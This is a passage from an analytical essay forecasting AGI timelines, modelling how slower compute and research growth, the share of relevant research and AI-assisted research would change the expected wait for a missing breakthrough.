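
g_Y = ε (1 + λ/β) g_C

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 percent. Slower growth in computing therefore slows the growth of the time horizon in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Because g_Y is proportional to g_C, halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon.

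Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year and λ/β at 0.95. In this version, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent. They estimate ε at about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent.

Proportionality requires ε to stay constant as models grow. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share training methods. A single straight line on logarithmic scales explained 91 percent of the variation within families, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The researchers call this consistent with their theory but not decisive, because they had only two families and the largest models improved somewhat less than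 the line implies.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which the growth of computing slows from about 2028. If that happens, AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the old trend had continued. The date for completing them 80 percent of the time slips by seven years. Harder milestones slip further because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. The longest waits in the earlier table grow the most for the same reason.

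The delays are longer still if returns to computing diminish. In a version where ε can fall as models grow, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven. Other assumptions lengthen the estimated delays. The model assumes that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower growth in experiments, but in the idea production function it adjusts gradually, so the early delays should be somewhat shorter. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more computing power.

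These forecasts are about improving present methods. They apply most directly to a missing breakthrough if the discovery comes when efficiency reaches some threshold. If the breakthrough is a single insight, only the part about experiments is relevant, and only if finding the insight takes large-scale experiments.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors gave a warning about future budgets in November 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent and closed nearly 12 percent below its October record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors feared the Democratic Party's victory in the midterm elections would delay data centre construction, and that higher interest rates would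 leave smaller companies short of money. The cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, reached a record.

Share prices are an indirect sign of research effort. They depend on the profits investors expect over many years, so they can fall while companies keep spending. They affect research effort mainly through financing, because a company with a lower share price and more expensive debt finds it harder to pay for the next data centre.

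Sales had not weakened by then. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, reported in November that its quarterly data centre revenue had risen 110 percent in a year, to $107.6 billion. But customers had placed most of those orders before shares fell, so forecasts of later spending are more informative.

The forecasts differ widely. The research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 106 percent in 2026 and 60 percent in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The bank UBS expected growth of 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, as Read reported in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

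Computing power would keep growing even under the UBS figures. If a dollar buys 40 percent more computing each year, as it did on average between 2006 and 2024, then 25 percent more spending buys 75 percent more new computing than the year before, and 6 percent more spending buys 48 percent more. Most of the older chips also remain in use. For computing power, the last column of the earlier table therefore describes a much worse case than UBS expected. It may be more accurate for the number of researchers, because hiring them does not get cheaper each year in a way that would keep their number growing on a flat budget.

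UBS also estimated in November that pauses in construction could put about 30 percent of the new American data centre capacity for 2028 at risk. If the whole world lost 30 percent of its additions that year, computing capacity would grow 2.1-fold instead of 2.6-fold, which is 79 percent of a normal year's growth on a logarithmic scale. If capabilities grow in proportion to computing, the delay would be about two and a half months. In these models, only a lasting change in the growth rate adds years to the wait.

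### How sharply the chance would fall

Some forecasters draw a stronger conclusion from the limits around 2030. They expect AGI either within a few years, while computing power and staff are growing quickly, or much later. On this view the yearly hazard is high now and will drop steeply.

Their critics accept that the hazard should fall if growth slows, but not that it should fall steeply. They argue that money and computers may take longer than planned to reach the right projects, and that a new insight may lead to others, each of which takes time to develop. They think a steep drop makes sense only if you have one specific method in mind and are sure that nothing similar will work if it fails.

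The idea production function can show how steep the drop should be. The table gives the chance of a discovery within one year in the same illustrative field, with Lindy's law counted from 2017.

| Assumption | In the next year | After five more years of failure | After ten more years of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance per researcher-year, growth continues | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Equal chance per researcher-year, effort levels off now | 19% | 10% | 7% |
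| Equal chance per 1% gain in A, growth continues | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Equal chance per 1% gain in A, effort levels off now | 9% | 4% | 2% |

If growth stops completely, the hazard gradually falls by about half over five years. In the second row, the true hazard stays constant and only the forecaster's estimate falls.

The drop is much steeper if effort has been tripling every year and percentage gains are what matter. All past effort then adds up to less than one year's work at the current level. If effort stops growing, the yearly percentage gain halves within eleven months and falls by about 85 percent within five years. So whether to expect a sudden drop depends largely on whether the search effort is computing power, which has grown this fast, or people, whose numbers have not.

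Uncertainty about how much is missing can also make the hazard fall over time. One participant in this debate defended a forecast with two peaks by saying that people can reasonably ask whether AGI is one, two or many insights away. Suppose the remaining work is equally likely to be easy, with a 20 percent chance of success each year, or hard, with a 1 percent chance. The overall hazard is 10.5 percent in the first year, 5.9 percent after five years of failure and 3.0 percent after ten. It declines smoothly even though the example has only two very different possibilities.

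Someone already sure that an idea is missing has less reason to expect a drop. If language models stop improving around 2030, people who expected them to become AGI should become much more pessimistic, but someone who believes a breakthrough is missing never counted on them. Alexander even expects a halt to help the search. He predicts "a few months of confusion" in which the leading laboratories try the alternatives they already know about, then resume scaling with whichever works. That would be a very short wait, but only if one of the existing proposals is right. Otherwise, the laboratories would have to look for a new idea just as investors were losing patience.

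## Whether all research effort counts toward an unknown idea

The calculations so far count every researcher-year in AI as part of the search for the missing breakthrough. A researcher's year spent making a chatbot answer faster counts as much as a year spent on a new theory of learning. This is reasonable if language models will grow into AGI, because both kinds of work may be improving the right thing. If an idea is missing, the assumption is strong, because it requires work on one kind of method to bring people closer to a different kind.

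The assumption can greatly change a forecast if the forecaster estimates the work required as an absolute amount. Suppose the discovery takes 20,000 researcher-years of relevant research. The 523,000 or so AI authors and inventors on Stanford HAI's list would finish in two weeks if all their work counted, but would need about two years if only 2 percent of it did.

### Why most of the work may be irrelevant

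The leading companies put most of their effort into refining language models, and they can have good commercial reasons to neglect the alternatives. One example is continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning from its work after release. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten think AGI requires it. Another replied that building it into the largest models makes little sense while companies replace those models every few months. Each business customer would need its own copy, which would have to start learning again after every upgrade.

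Tsvi Benson-Tilsen holds that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and that humans have found few of them. He doesn't believe the large companies are working on such ideas, so the search wouldn't go faster if they worked three times as fast. He also thinks deep ideas come from very few people, after long struggle. As he reads the history of ideas, most people never have one, a lucky person has one in a lifetime, and only the greatest minds have several. He wouldn't expect someone with ten times as much free time to have ten times as many.

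The idea production function can't account for such people, because it treats all research effort as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, under this function, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper calls this implausible. A low value of the duplication parameter, λ, only raises the number of students needed.

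If deep ideas also take years of thought by one person, extra researchers help only after a delay. Suppose an idea takes ten years to mature. This year's ideas come from people who started in 2016, and in a field growing at a continuous 20 percent a year, only about a seventh as many people started then as start now. The number of new ideas still grows by 20 percent a year, because it tracks the number of people who started ten years earlier. Forecasts that assume steady growth therefore still hold, but a sudden expansion of the field would add no ideas for a decade.

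Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a small group could take a new kind of AI a long way. Once such a system is useful for anything important, he thinks it may be only dozens or hundreds of researcher-years from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every kind of thinking. Thirty people can do 90 researcher-years of work in three years. He adds that the right approach may already exist in obscure papers, but lack some key piece and barely work on toy problems.

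If Byrnes is right, the size of the whole field is a poor guide to the length of the wait, and a forecaster would do better to count the small groups trying something really different. But he offered his estimate as an opinion, without an argument. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that closing the gap must take at least thousands of researcher-years. He reasoned that the leading companies already do hundreds or a few thousand researcher-years of work each year, and that the gap looks larger than one year of their progress. This reply estimates the work needed from the pace of language models, but Byrnes thinks a different kind of system would close the gap much faster.

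### Why it may still count

AI companies can change direction when their methods stop producing improvements. The colleague who debated Tsvi once worried that they were too committed to scaling to try anything else, but he changed his mind in 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The release is decent evidence that companies will adopt new training procedures, but weaker evidence that they would replace the language model itself, because the reasoning models kept the transformer and the initial training on human text.

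The same debater doubts that the known shortcomings are as deep as they look. Tsvi pointed out that language models need far more data than a child does. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much text as a person encounters, researchers adjusted the transformer's design and repeated the training data more often. Their models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. If such adjustments can close the gap with humans, ordinary work on present methods counts in full. But GPT-2 could write passable paragraphs and was nowhere near general intelligence, so whether they can close most of that gap is still untested.

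Current research also produces tools that are useful for other approaches, including faster chips, better software and methods for training large networks reliably. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI roughly $4.6 million. A forecaster later estimated that the same amount of computation cost about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. By his rough estimate, a human brain performs about as much computation in a lifetime as training GPT-3 took. Demand for language models paid for better chips, so small groups can now afford experiments that only a few companies could pay for in 2020.

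It is also hard to tell in advance which work is relevant. Google researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, and the neural networks that greatly improved the chess program Stockfish came from outside chess. A strict count of people who say they are looking for a new route to AGI would have left out the developers of both.

A larger field also contains more exceptional people. If one researcher in 10,000 is capable of a deep idea, the 523,000 on Stanford HAI's list include about 52 of them. If the field doubles and the newcomers are as able as those already there, the number rises to about 104. But if the most gifted joined first, and only one newcomer in 100,000 is capable of a deep idea, it rises only to about 57.

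The gain is smaller still if the idea depends on the single best researcher. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people is on average about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 is about 4.4. Tsvi's view of talent is therefore compatible with using growth in research effort, provided several people could have the idea and the field keeps attracting equally talented newcomers.

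### A field in which 2 percent of the work is relevant

Nobody has measured what share of AI research bears on a missing breakthrough, but some forecasts don't depend on it. If the share has always been 2 percent, both yearly relevant effort and its cumulative total are a fiftieth of the figures for the whole field, and a 1 percent rise in total effort means a 1 percent rise in relevant effort. The equal-percentage assumption is that each 1 percent gain in technology is equally likely to bring the discovery. Under that assumption, the expected wait is exactly the same as if all the research counted.

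The share of research effort that is relevant also cancels out of the forecast if each relevant researcher-year has the same unknown chance of success and the forecaster estimates that chance from past failure by Lindy's law. Counting only relevant researcher-years raises the estimated chance of success for each one but leaves proportionally fewer of them.

A changing share does affect the wait. In the illustrative field, total effort grows at a continuous 20 percent a year, with no crowding (λ = 1) and Lindy's law counted from 2017. Measured in units of this year's relevant effort, the cumulative total is 5, about six times the total in 2017 (e^1.8 ≈ 6.05). Under the equal-percentage assumption, there is an even chance that the discovery comes before the total rises sixfold again, to 30.2.

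Now suppose the relevant share starts to fall by a continuous 10 percent a year, so that it halves every seven years. Relevant effort grows by only 10 percent a year, and after t years its total is

5 + (e^(0.1t) − 1)/0.1 = 10e^(0.1t) − 5

This reaches 30.2 after 12.6 years, compared with nine years at a constant share. The same calculation gives the other waits in the table.

| Relevant share of research effort | Median wait if each 1% gain in technology has an equal chance | Median wait if each relevant researcher-year has an equal chance |
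|---|---|---|
| Constant, whether 2% or 100% | 9.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 2% until now, then halving every seven years | 12.6 | 3.5 |
| 2% until now, then falling as fast as total effort grows | 25 | 4.2 |
| 10% in 2017, 2% now and still falling | 20 | 7.6 |
| 10% in 2017, 2% from now on | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 2% until now, then 20% | 2.0 | 0.4 |

In the fourth row, total effort has grown sixfold since 2017 but relevant effort has grown by only a fifth, because nearly all the expansion went into present methods. Critics of language models believe something close to this happened. In this scenario, the wait is more than twice as long as the estimate from counting the whole field. Similarly, if relevant effort has grown by 3 percent a year instead of 11, Davidson's researcher-year method gives a 3.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 7.9 percent.

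The last row corresponds to Alexander's prediction that laboratories will turn to other ideas when scaling stops working. Moving a fifth of the field's effort to the search would cut the median wait to two years or less, assuming that people who have spent years on language models are immediately as productive at something else. This estimate also leaves out the time before the move. If scaling keeps working until 2032, the share of effort spent on the search could stay low or keep falling until then.

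It is unclear how much of AI research effort goes to approaches other than language models, or whether that share is rising or falling. The Decoder reports that a growing number of AI researchers consider language models a dead end and are pushing for new architectures, but the field is growing too, so their share of it could still be shrinking. Yearly figures since 2017 for the people and money behind these other approaches would be more useful here than a better estimate of the field's total size.

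### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could multiply effort much faster than hiring can. If their work counts the same way as human work, the idea production function gives the effect on the wait. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* integrates the function and shows that the level of technology depends on the running total of S^λ, research effort corrected for crowding. For any value of β, a field must add a fixed amount to that total to reach a given level.

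Suppose the discovery is ten years away with effort growing at a continuous 20 percent a year from a starting level of 1. Without crowding, the amount of work still needed is

(e^(0.2 × 10) − 1)/0.2 ≈ 31.9

Now let AI systems multiply effort tenfold at once, with the same growth afterwards. The new wait, t, satisfies

10 × (e^(0.2t) − 1)/0.2 = 31.9

so e^(0.2t) = 1.639 and t ≈ 2.5 years. The wait falls to a quarter instead of a tenth because most of the work in the original ten years would have come near the end, when the field was several times larger.

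With λ = 0.5, corrected effort grows by 10 percent a year and the work still needed is (e^(0.1 × 10) − 1)/0.1, or 17.2. A tenfold increase in effort raises the pace only by the square root of ten, about 3.16, so

3.16 × (e^(0.1t) − 1)/0.1 = 17.2

and t ≈ 4.3 years. The same steps give the waits for other multipliers:

| Effort multiplied at once by | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years |
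| 2 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Crowding could be worse among AI systems than among people, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas. In the AI 2027 scenario, a company runs 330,000 copies of an AI researcher at 57 times human thinking speed, which comes to 1.6 million researcher-years in a month. One of the scenario's forecasters suggested that so many copies might speed up a team of 100 only about 50-fold, although they outnumber it 3,300 to one. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.48 (3,300^0.48 ≈ 50).

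Thinking faster avoids this problem, since a single fast researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. It would also help with Tsvi's slow ideas. At 57 times human speed, ten years of thought take about nine weeks. But experiments don't speed up in the same way, and compute and labour may be poor substitutes for each other.

The tenfold example also assumes that AI can help with every part of the search. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into many tasks and lets AI perform only a share of them, α. Human researchers then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which limit the whole. With unlimited copies of the AI, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

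(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At the paper's value of 0.61, AI that can do half the tasks can raise effort at most about sixfold, and a tenfold rise requires AI that can do at least 59 percent of them. If the tasks cannot replace one another at all (σ = 0), AI that can do half of them can at most double effort, and a tenfold rise requires AI that can do at least 90 percent.

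The value of α may be much lower for the missing breakthrough than for AI research in general. If AI can do only a tenth of the tasks involved in finding it, the limit is 1.3-fold, even at σ = 0.61. Tsvi thought language models were unlikely to speed up the relevant research much more than twofold. Byrnes expects them to help, but only in the way that programming libraries and online paper archives have. A forecast based on past progress already accounts for the usual supply of new tools.

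Another participant in Tsvi's debate disagreed and thought the bottleneck was the time to build and test ideas, since many people already have good ones. He said an AI system that could turn an idea into a working experiment would make him about ten times as fast. Tsvi answered that models are worst at writing code for truly new ideas. This reply is probably weaker now that coding systems have improved a great deal, but faster testing helps only if somebody already has the right idea.

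### How much AI speeds up research now

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team studied the company for 11 weeks, with access to internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

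The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is getting harder in general.

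A doubled pace is a modest change compared with the tenfold example. It would cut a ten-year wait to 7.2 years with λ = 1 and to 6.2 years with λ = 0.5. The wait is shorter with crowding (λ = 0.5) because METR measured the pace of progress, and doubling that pace matters more when the growth of effort adds less. These figures apply to the missing breakthrough only if the search for it sped up as much as progress on tasks with clear answers.

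Some readers of the assessment expect much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

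Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large that gain must be for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. They measured AI systems on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. One unit is roughly the difference between two neighbouring Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The acceleration sustains itself if

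r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, and e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more unit on the index. The index rises 6.5 units when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold. With r = 1, e must exceed 0.15, which means each unit of capability must make research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent per unit. Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9 percent per unit (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087). An average of 15 percent per unit would have required a more than ninefold gain.

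Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, which would put the true figure below 9 percent. But an average over 16 units doesn't show any recent increase, and they expect that each unit now adds more than it used to. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r. Other estimates of efficiency growth imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1, which put the threshold anywhere from 38 percent down to 7 percent. A 9 percent gain would exceed the threshold only near the low end of that range.

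METR's doubled pace is consistent with a gain below the threshold. AI can speed up research considerably even if each round of improvement adds less than the next one requires, but the acceleration then lasts only as long as companies keep adding people and computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is also inconclusive. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of its simulations. The share ranged from zero among those with the slowest growth in efficiency to 85 percent among those with the fastest.

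For someone waiting for one idea, the kind of research that speeds up matters more than crossing the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new architectures. Such gains can run out quickly. If a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes, and AI eliminates the computing power needed for one, the run needs half as much as before. Further work on that process can't reduce the total any more. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI agents will keep improving benchmark results while remaining less useful for major breakthroughs, such as models that learn efficiently in new surroundings. But they note that a system built to improve benchmark results might discover such a learning method.

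### Can AI systems find a new method?

OpenAI publishes figures on how its own agents perform, most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of tasks writing complex code for running finished models. Some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agents' work in a day.

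These tasks are short compared with the years that a new paradigm may take. An agent that had a 46 percent chance of completing each task and could not correct its mistakes would finish only 2 percent of projects made up of five such tasks in a row. In practice, more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported in September. People also still chose the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. This arrangement increases the amount of work done to carry out ideas more than it increases the number of ideas.

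A test by Epoch AI addresses the question more directly. Researchers asked AI models to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models could spend thousands of dollars on computing time for experiments, but the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human technique's gain. In a separate trial in mid-2026, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both results.

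These tests are harder than finishing an assigned task and easier than finding the missing breakthrough. Owen and Bye set a clear goal with a measurable score, and they chose a problem that people had already solved. Still, a low score on one technique doesn't rule out AI finding comparable techniques for other problems, and new models arrive every few months.

The evidence on judgment is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. They also cite a study in which experts rated AI research ideas highly relative to human ones. But choosing well among the next steps of a project is different from starting an unusual project, and a good rating for an untested idea does not show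 that it works.

Much of what AI has contributed to its own training so far is small adjustments. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on his language-model training program for about two days, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together shortened training by around 11 percent. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the program by hand. This work is valuable, and it counts the same as any other research effort in the idea production function, but adjusting a transformer may not bring researchers any closer to finding its replacement.

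Mathematics is the strongest evidence that AI can do more than adjust existing ideas. In 2026, AI systems helped to prove several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, as Williams reported in November. This is not what one would expect from Tsvi's view that deep ideas come from rare minds and long struggle. Marcus pointed out that Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the proof took a talented person as well as AI, but generations of talented people had failed to prove the hypothesis before.

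The example of the proofs applies to AI research only to the extent that its ideas can be checked. A computer can confirm a finished proof quickly and with certainty, so an AI system can try huge numbers of approaches and discard the failures. To test a new network design, a researcher has to train it, and a small test can mislead. For example, the transformer's advantage over the older design was much smaller in modest models than in the largest ones. An idea that helped only at large scale might look useless in every small experiment.

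If the missing idea improves some score in small models, AI systems could search for it much as they search for proofs, and the tenfold example may be too conservative. If the idea helps only in large models, or only with abilities nobody yet knows how to score, testing each candidate would take an expensive training run or months of human judgment. More AI researchers would then produce candidates faster than anyone could test them.
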